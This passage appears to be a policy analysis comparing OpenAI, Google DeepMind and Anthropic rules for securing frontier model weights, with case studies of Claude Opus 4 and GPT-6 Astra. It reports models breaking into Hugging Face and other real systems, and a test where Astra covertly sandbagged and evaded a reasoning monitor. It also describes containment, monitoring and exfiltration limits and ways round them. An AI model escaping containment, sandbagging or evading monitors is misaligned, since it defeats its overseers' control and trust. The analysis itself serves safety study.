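In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of the text dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that had once been hypothetical. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was also building in security safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones when it scaled up post-training.

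OpenAI appears not to have published a new edition by mid-November 2026, and it was still using the old thresholds in September, when it designated Astra its first Critical model. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes some of the company's new procedures. A model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. This fills a gap in version 2, which has no general rule that a model must pass a review before employees start using it.

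The review considers whether all the protections together are enough for the model's abilities and the access it will have. Much of what OpenAI describes is containment. For example, it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. Cutting the machines off from the internet also makes theft harder, and it resembles one of the measures that RAND lists for SL5. But the first review comes when a model leaves the research stage, after its weights have existed for some time. Until then, their protection depends on the rules for the research stage.

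When OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document adds some detail to Appendix C.3 on securing unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts the weights in storage and while they move between machines, requires more than one person to approve access, and by default restricts what the machines running its models can send out. It also lists its security certifications. Like the appendix, the document describes controls without specifying which attackers they should stop.

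### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous ability. It introduced these recommendations in the second version of its framework, in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in late July 2026. The table shows what the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) recommends for each of its "Critical Capability Levels".

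| What the model can do | Recommended level | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Theft could be highly damaging, but the people it would help most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt after a theft |
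| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm builds up slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | 3 | A thief could use it to build stronger models, but would lack the systems around it |
| Automate the work of any AI research team at Google at a similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities |

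The numbers refer to RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind added "2+", which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. These might include background checks, a team dedicated to insider threats and exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups.

Google DeepMind's reasoning resembles the rule P ≤ T / H, but without numbers. It asks who would steal the model and how much damage they could do with it, and recommends better security where the damage would be greater and harder to undo. It rejects higher security levels for hacking and manipulation partly because they would slow innovation.

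One weakness of the argument about weapons is that it assumes the thief and the eventual user are the same person. A low-skilled terrorist may be unable to break into Google, but a criminal syndicate could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could publish them. The extra measures in 2+ partly address this problem because they target insiders and skilled criminals, though not states.

### How far the recommendation binds

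Google DeepMind applies its framework's security levels to further development as well as release, but it requires safeguards against misuse only for releases outside the company.

But the levels are recommendations. Google DeepMind will go ahead if the weights have reached the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". It may base this assessment on its security matching or exceeding what other developers give similar models. It may also go ahead if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

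The comparison with other developers can become circular. Suppose three companies have models that call for level 3, and all three protect them at level 2. If they all followed this clause, each could point to the other two and call its own security adequate, and none would have to improve or stop. Google DeepMind must make a judgement when its security falls short, but only an unfavourable judgement would delay the model. Under the definition used here, this is a security condition only in a weak sense.

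The levels are also flexible, because Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND lists for them. It can point out that RAND never intended those lists as a compliance standard. But if level 3 means only security "generally aligned" with RAND's goals, an inspector has to judge whether the company's own measures achieve those goals rather than check for particular ones.

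The trigger may also come late. Google DeepMind checks some versions of a model during development and sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn that the model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. But it promises a full assessment of the model's critical abilities only before the first external release, and it may skip even this for a small release to trusted testers. So although the security recommendation covers training, the company may not know that it applies until training is over.

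Google DeepMind does not name the person or committee that makes the decision. For releases, it refers to "the appropriate governance function", and a short section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, welcomes the new 2+ level but finds the governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

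If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan. The plan is usually to apply the safeguards in the framework, but if the company decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. The framework has no clause on deleting weights or on pausing a training run because security is behind schedule. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to inform the government where that would help.

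### The three policies compared

| | Anthropic 2.2 (no longer in force) | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers it** | Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below a threshold | The advisory group judges that the model is High or Critical | The company judges that the model has reached a critical level |
| **Security required** | High protection against listed attackers, excluding states that target the company | High: a list of practices. Critical: a standard that version 2 leaves unwritten | Level 2+, 3 or 4, interpreted as goals |
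| **Steps covered** | Storage, further training and release | High: security during development and release. Critical: all further development | Further development and release |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse their decisions | An unnamed governance function, at least for releases |
| **If security falls short** | Equivalent interim protection, or deletion; no training of comparable models | High: no stated consequence. Critical: halt | The company may judge its existing security adequate |

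The counts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also cover nine other developers, do not show these differences. A promise to delete a badly protected model can be counted the same way as a recommendation that the company may set aside.

All three companies treat the ability to do AI research as a reason for strong security. Google DeepMind reserves its two highest levels for it, and Anthropic required protection against states before a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. They disagree more about hacking. OpenAI would halt development of a model with Critical hacking abilities, Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ for its hacking threshold, and Anthropic's 2025 policy had no hacking threshold. The comparison is rough because these thresholds describe different degrees of ability. Still, a developer's obligations for a powerful hacking model could differ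 greatly depending on which policy it followed.

### No policy states a probability

None of these policies contains a numerical limit on the probability of theft. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control over a model. The document gives no figures for these estimates, sets no limit on them and includes no separate estimate for theft. The companies may use such numbers internally, but outsiders cannot tell from the published policies whether a given probability of theft would stop a model from being trained or released.

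The policies use words such as "highly protected", "sufficiently minimize", "acceptable" and "adequate" instead of a number, and these words can cover very different levels of risk. Suppose five groups within the scope of a security standard each make one independent attempt a year to steal the weights. One manager thinks "highly protected" means a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, and another thinks it means 99%. The yearly chance of theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, on the first reading and 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, on the second. Both managers could sign a statement that the company meets its standard, but under the 10% limit from the earlier example, the developer would have to stop on the first reading and could proceed on the second.

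In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks in practice. The framework explains what evidence the advisory group should consider, including the model's abilities, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the risk from other companies' models. But it doesn't say how much risk may remain. The word "sufficiently" allows OpenAI to stop short of reducing the risk as far as possible, at a point that the framework leaves to the company's leaders.

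Google DeepMind's term "acceptable" is also a problem because the company weighs safety against innovation when it decides whether a safeguard is proportionate. Two models with the same risk of theft could therefore be judged differently if one was expected to bring larger benefits, and the framework doesn't specify how much extra risk a given benefit justifies.

Listing the attackers a standard covers makes it clearer, but the list can leave out most of the risk. In the invented example from the earlier sections, criminals and insiders had a combined 2.9% chance of stealing the weights in a year, while the state had a 20% chance. A developer whose standard excluded targeted attacks by states could stop every criminal and insider, meet its standard, and still have a 20% chance of losing the weights that year. Multiplied by the state's H of 0.5%, that chance equals the whole tolerance of 0.1%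 a year.

A named security level doesn't determine the yearly chance of theft, because that also depends on how often the attacker tries. It sets no limit on how long a company may keep a dangerous model while working towards that level.

Some vagueness is justified, because a developer that published every detail of its defences would help attackers plan around them. Detailed rules also go out of date. Anthropic found that specific testing procedures could become obsolete when researchers developed new techniques, and Google DeepMind expects the measures needed for each security level to change substantially. A policy that required a particular kind of encryption might oblige the company to keep using it after something better became available.

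This argument applies to the security measures, but much less to the result they should achieve. A developer could state which attackers its security must stop, with what probability, over what period and by what date, without revealing anything about its network. With invented numbers, such a rule might read: "We will not continue training a High model unless independent assessors estimate the yearly chance of theft at below 3% for criminals and insiders together, and below 7% for states." The estimates would be uncertain and the developer could dispute them with the assessors, but it could not change the limits without changing the policy.

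The policies leave the meaning of their most important words to the people who decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic said in 2025 that where its policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the text in the next update.

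## What happened when models reached the thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to apply their policies to a model that might have crossed a threshold for stricter protection. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Neither company was sure at first whether its model had crossed the threshold, and both tightened their protections without waiting to be sure. Anthropic had prepared its security in advance and announced no pause. OpenAI stopped part of its work for weeks, but it was more worried that its models would escape than that someone would steal them.

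### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic started preparing before it had a model that needed ASL-3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the first weapons threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved somewhat on tests related to making biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it therefore decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that ASL-3 was needed. It wanted the protections ready before they might be required and expected to have to improve them with experience.

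Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tested it told Anthropic that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried before. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still evaluating whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and it said it might return to ASL-2 if the stricter protections turned out to be unnecessary. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved more modestly, did not come near the ASL-3 threshold.

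Anthropic's rule of treating a model as over the threshold unless tests show otherwise was useful here. The company found that models closer to a threshold take longer to assess. A developer that waits for a firm answer will therefore leave its weights under weaker protection for longest when they are most likely to be dangerous.

Anthropic's report doesn't give the dates when the controls took effect or training ended. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had decided to prepare the controls, but an outsider can't tell whether the weights were ever held under ASL-2 security after they had become dangerous. The case shows that Anthropic had a standard in place at release, but it is weaker evidence about the months of training and testing before that.

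### The security around the weights

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. It designed them around six ways an attacker might reach the weights or get them out: taking over employees' devices, tampering with suppliers or software, physical attacks, breaking into cloud systems, expanding limited access, and sending the data out.

The most unusual control was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are large files, so a thief who has broken in still has to send out a lot of data. A low enough limit makes the theft slow and easy to notice, and security systems can then block the traffic. To set the limit, Anthropic also had to work out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

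In an example with invented numbers, copying two terabytes of weights takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second, but 18.5 days if the developer limits the connection to ten megabits a second. If the developer has a 10% chance each day of noticing the transfer, the thief succeeds 14% of the time under that limit. But a thief who first compresses the files to a tenth of their size needs less than two days and succeeds 82% of the time. The developer therefore has to set the limit according to how small a thief could make the files, the problem that Brown and colleagues' work on compression raised.

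Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make unnoticed theft very difficult even for an attacker who had already compromised much of the company, so it wasn't claiming that level of protection in May 2025. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

Most of the other controls follow established practice at security-conscious companies. Anthropic uses two-party control for access to the weights, as it had recommended to the industry in July 2023, and employees also have to sign in with a physical security key. Company devices run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and digital signatures. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes. Partners that host the model on their own machines must have equivalent controls.

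Nearly all the evidence that these measures worked comes from Anthropic. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements, but the report doesn't cite an outside audit that found the finished controls sufficient. Security staff made up 5.2% of employees, counting people in "security-adjacent roles", which was just inside the 5–10% that Anthropic had expected to need. One of Anthropic's next steps was "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls did not yet apply everywhere.

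### Which employees the standard covered

Anthropic narrowed the standard shortly before applying it. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May, and the company released Opus 4 later that month. The new version still listed employees among the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop, but a footnote restricted this to "basic insider risk". The standard therefore excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has permanent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It also excludes any employee working for a state.

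The terms "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" are misleading because they classify people by access, not skill. A salesperson who can't request access to the weights is a basic insider even if they are an expert hacker. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, such as engineers who can request access, whatever their skill, even though these are the people who could take the weights most easily.

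The timing invites the criticism that Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Under the earlier wording, if the company couldn't protect the weights against its own engineers, it would have had to adopt an equivalent interim measure or, failing that, delete the weights. With the footnote, it could declare the standard met. Anthropic's report doesn't show whether the company would have failed the earlier version, but the standard constrains Anthropic only weakly if the company can change it in the month it applies.

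The narrower standard also fits poorly with Anthropic's summary of version 2.2. There, Anthropic promises high protection against "non-state attackers", which include an engineer acting alone. ASL-3 also falls short of RAND's SL3 in this respect, because SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees.

In the footnote, Anthropic gives no reason for the exclusion and says only that it is committed to improving these protections as it prepares for higher security levels. Its reason for excluding states that target the company is that the model shouldn't add much to their abilities. That reason doesn't apply to engineers. Most software engineers have a technical degree and no experience with biological weapons, so they resemble the people the weapons threshold describes. An engineer could also sell the weights or publish them.

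A better defence is that people with legitimate access are very hard to stop, and a company should not set a standard it cannot meet. In practice, Anthropic's protection also went further than the footnote required. An engineer acting alone still needed a colleague's approval to reach the weights and then had to get the files past the limit on outgoing data. But two employees working together could approve each other's requests, and one person might be able to steal the weights alone with an exception to one of the controls.

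In the invented example from the earlier sections, insiders stealing the weights caused a 0.08% yearly chance of catastrophe, compared with a tolerance of 0.1%. If most of that risk came from employees with access, whom a standard like Anthropic's doesn't cover, a developer could fully meet the standard and the risk from those employees could still use up most of its tolerance.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was already tightening its security when it tested Astra. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided which workloads could resume, one by one. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that model activity had also exceeded its intended limits during tests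 at two outside partners.

Two days later, in the evening, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, which a White House official confirmed to Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The dates in the table come from OpenAI's own posts.

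| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, and paused Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; kept its largest planned run on hold and many other workloads paused |
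| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release; kept some smaller experimental training runs on hold |
| 3 September | Released Astra and published its system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards |

The 7 August pause applied to activities that did not meet the new requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, more monitoring, and the stronger protection for weights. By 18 August, some Astra training and testing met the requirements and was continuing, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

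OpenAI wrote that the measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

The cause of the two-week pause is less clear. On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training infrastructure. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the pause's start and end dates, so part of it may have come before the company suspected that Astra was Critical. The pause therefore can't simply be counted as the framework's response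 to a Critical model.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the framework's Critical thresholds sounded "extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing version 2, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached one of these thresholds.

The strongest evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from tests on widely used software. Experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened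 operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking requires success against hardened targets, so these results gave the company some grounds for arguing that Astra fell short. OpenAI deserves credit for designating Astra Critical anyway.

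The card also reports a problem with using tests to trigger requirements. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the result isn't evidence that it underperformed on its own. The result matters most for the thresholds that OpenAI judged Astra not to have reached (Critical in biology and High in self-improvement), because a low score there leads to weaker requirements.

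### Did OpenAI halt development?

The framework's table requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that failed its new requirements and continued the work that met them, which is not a halt in the ordinary sense. Axios described OpenAI's approach as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

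OpenAI can argue that the halt didn't yet apply. The table covers models that have reached the Critical threshold, and until 1 September the company had said only that Astra might have reached it. Another passage in the framework covers models that OpenAI *forecasts* will become Critical, and it requires additional safeguards during development but not a halt. OpenAI's actions in August fit that passage well. The company could also argue that it specified a Critical standard when it set the new requirements, which on a literal reading would have ended any halt almost at once.

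Under the first argument, a developer could avoid ever having to halt by waiting to designate a model as Critical until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI hadn't designated Astra as Critical before 1 September, and when it did, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI said it used the time to gather more evidence, which may well be true, but under its framework a company that deliberately delayed the designation wouldn't have to halt either.

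Under a rule like Anthropic's, the model would have counted as Critical from 7 August. The halt would then have lasted until OpenAI could show that it had a Critical standard, and OpenAI would have had to explain on 28 August why it could restart the large run. The larger runs it had been holding back were for future versions of Astra, so four days before it formally declared the current model Critical, it resumed work on a successor that would probably be more capable.

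OpenAI does not appear to have published the standard itself. In August it described measures such as separating risky workloads from the internet and from each other. On 1 September it wrote that it had "established higher bars" for the training environment and restarted the run after putting the new requirements in place. It didn't publish those bars in either post. The security appendix of version 2 covers only High models, and OpenAI appears not to have published its rewritten framework by mid-November.

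OpenAI may have an internal standard for security at the Critical level. The system card summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that OpenAI thinks could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group used that report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Outsiders can see who decided and some of what they considered, but they can't check Astra's security against a Critical standard because they don't know what that standard requires.

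### How much of this concerned theft

OpenAI strengthened its protection against theft. The new requirements of 7 August included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", so Astra work that lacked them had to stop. The August pause is therefore a real example of a security condition, although theft was only one of several concerns. According to the system card's section on internal deployment, OpenAI secured Astra's checkpoints with encryption and stricter access controls. The section does not specify which attackers these measures are meant to stop, how many people can still reach the weights or whether anyone outside the company tested the protection.

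OpenAI did not name theft as a danger when it explained why Astra was safe enough to release. In its post of 1 September, it wrote that it had to cover two pathways to severe harm, both during development and before release. One is malicious actors using the model, and the other is the model taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI named the same two in the system card when explaining how it designed its safeguards.

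"Malicious actors using the model" could include someone who has stolen it. But the protections OpenAI describes for this pathway work only while the user relies on OpenAI for access, so they would not hinder someone who had stolen the weights. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work.

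OpenAI was more explicit about theft in its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, where it promised security tailored "to prevent model exfiltration", meaning the removal of the model from the company's systems. If OpenAI had stated which thieves Astra's security should stop and how it had tested that security, readers could have seen whether the company had considered theft separately.

In one of its own tests, OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges based on software like that in the company's internal systems, including programs that run code, read files or control outgoing traffic. Astra broke through 10 of them, including one of the three programs that control outgoing traffic, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. OpenAI says that its security doesn't depend on these programs, because further layers surround them. Still, a human thief with a model as capable as Astra could attack the same kinds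 of software, and limits on outgoing data like Anthropic's are only as strong as the systems that enforce them. The results suggest that a developer that trains such a model should raise its estimate of how likely an attempted theft is to succeed, including theft of its own weights.

### Why containment came first

OpenAI's main concern throughout August was containment. On 18 August, it named three safeguards for more capable models: monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security measures to limit what AI systems "can access or affect". The monitoring looks for models that gain unauthorised access, steal data or try to defeat their safeguards. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

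Some of these changes also make theft harder. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced employees' and systems' standing access, and improved its security logs. But a developer can contain a model well and still protect it badly against theft. Isolating a training run from the internet does little against an administrator who is allowed to copy the checkpoints, and a monitor that checks a model's reasoning won't detect a person copying files.

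It makes sense that OpenAI gave containment priority, because its models had just broken into another company, whereas nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic then found that its models had also breached real systems during tests. Both companies therefore had direct evidence that containment had failed. A successful theft might go unnoticed, so a developer that strengthens its security only in response to known incidents will tend to neglect theft.

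## Whether one developer can keep the condition while rivals do not

When a developer stops work because its security is inadequate, its rivals carry on. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 lasted weeks, but protecting weights against the most capable states could take years. A company that paused for that long might let competitors who worry less about theft take the lead. Anthropic accepted a version of this argument in February 2026 and dropped its implied promise to pause.

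### The argument against stopping alone

The public faces the combined risk from every developer's models, and a pause by one company removes only that company's share. Its customers move to rivals, who spend the extra revenue on more chips and larger training runs, and researchers who want to work on the best models leave. After a year or two, the company that stopped has an outdated model and little influence, and a rival with weaker security has the world's most capable model. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic argued that the least careful companies would then set the pace for the whole field, and that careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

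If a careful developer pauses and a careless rival overtakes it, the risk of a dangerous theft could rise. In an example with invented numbers, the careful developer has an 8.1% chance each year of having its model stolen, the rival has a 22.3% chance, and a theft is dangerous only if the thief gets the best model in the world. The yearly chance of a dangerous theft then rises from 8.1% to 22.3% when the rival takes the lead.

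That result depends on the careful developer having better security than its rival. A company can be strict about misuse by customers and still protect its weights no better than its rivals do, and one that has just failed its own security condition should doubt that its security is better. The result also depends on the second-best model being harmless. If the two models are about equally dangerous, a thief can take either, and the chance that at least one is stolen is 28.6% if both companies continue and 22.3% if the careful developer stops before it has dangerous weights.

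### Whether a company can keep out a state

The argument is stronger if no company could meet the condition alone. In the post announcing version 3, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the protections for its higher thresholds might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an example, it quoted RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

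RAND did write this, but in 2024 and about SL5. Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 to the industry instead of promising it alone, and SL4 has to stop states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones. RAND's remark about outside help was also about adopting *all* the SL5 measures, so a company could adopt some of them alone. The quotation is good evidence that no company could promise SL5 in 2024, but not much evidence about SL4.

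Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, gave a better reason to doubt that Anthropic could meet the old requirements, which was that it had too little time. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so tightly that the effect would be similar. On this view, the obstacle is how fast the company wants to develop models. Slowing down would make better security possible, and the dispute is about whether one company should do so alone.

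### What Anthropic promises in version 3

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has removed its commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. They write for GovAI but give their own views.

The old promise always had an exception. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened it to cover any other developer that was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, but would press the US government to act. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were lax, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it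 has a clear lead.

Anthropic therefore lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry. The table covers the three thresholds where Anthropic mentions theft in those recommendations.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends that all developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Take precautions against opportunistic theft |
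| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Reach security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of AI development and publish Risk Reports | Reach roughly SL4, and restrain even insiders with the most access, including the chief executive |

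Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. But ASL-3 is now the only security standard it promises to maintain whatever its rivals do, and that standard does not cover theft by states that target the company or by engineers who can request access to the weights. For models that could do the work of whole research teams, the middle column lists security research but no required level of security. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to keep its remaining promises.

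In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The Roadmap sets dated goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable" but not hard commitments. The company says it will try to avoid weakening a goal just because it can't reach it. One security goal is to start "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met a different goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by completing an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards against misuse. This suggests that setting public goals can help a company get work done. It is weaker evidence about SL4, since Anthropic had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching.

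If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals' models, its Risk Report must compare their abilities and safeguards with those of Anthropic's models. The report must also state the benefits of continuing and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the promise to pause or changing the recommendation of SL4.

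- **3.1 (2 April)** clarified that Anthropic may consider pausing even where the policy doesn't require it.
- **3.2 (29 April)** gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
- **3.3 (26 May)** redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons around the replacement of scarce experts.
- **3.4 (8 July)** revised the threshold for automated research, which a company can now reach by doubling the pace of AI progress, provided AI plausibly caused much of the increase.

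### The promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of version 3.4, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its rivals. The first two apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
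2. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay its own work until it does.
3. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race where at least one serious competitor has weak protection. Anthropic left this case out deliberately because it thinks stopping alone would do harm there. It would also need to know about rivals' unreleased models and safeguards to apply the first two commitments, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Karnofsky sees the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions and expects its benefits and drawbacks to be small.

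In November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company based this finding on "what we expect from future models", not its current ones. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress to need at least ASL-4 security. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold triggers the company's plans for security research and monitoring, and any duty to delay depends on its competitors.

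The policy may change again. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic was considering an update that month to preserve human control over the development of its leading models.

### Karnofsky's case against costly triggers

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. Speaking for himself, he argued that the old policy was making the company's safety work worse, even before it had forced a pause.

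One problem was the effect on risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have done the company great harm. Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to any.

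He also thought the policy had distorted security priorities. Preparing for ASL-3 led Anthropic to build up its security staff and limit how fast data could leave its systems, both of which he considered worthwhile. But he worried that concentrating on protecting the model weights had drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. The ASL-4 target was so distant that the company could either gamble on measures unlikely to succeed or improve gradually and hope the deadline did not come soon. He concluded that a target works best when it is difficult but achievable.

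Finally, Karnofsky doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. Early advocates of these policies had hoped that crossing a threshold would give governments a clear reason to act. But Anthropic found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that a model's biological risk was low, but could not show that it was high. Even a large laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models appeared before such studies finished. Karnofsky expected a company that paused in this zone to look alarmist while its competitors raised money and hired away its staff. He thought a pause might be right in other circumstances, but did not trust anyone to define them in advance.

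The point about risk assessment is the most serious, because a security condition depends on honest judgements about both the model and its protection. But that is also a reason to give those judgements to an outside assessor, who would feel much less pressure if their income didn't depend on the model's release. Even with the trigger removed, a company that wants to proceed is still tempted to distort its risk assessments, because it can now benefit from overstating how dangerous its rivals are. The problem with SL4 as a target is also partly timing. Anthropic could have set dates for reaching intermediate security levels and still committed to a delay if it missed them.

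### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

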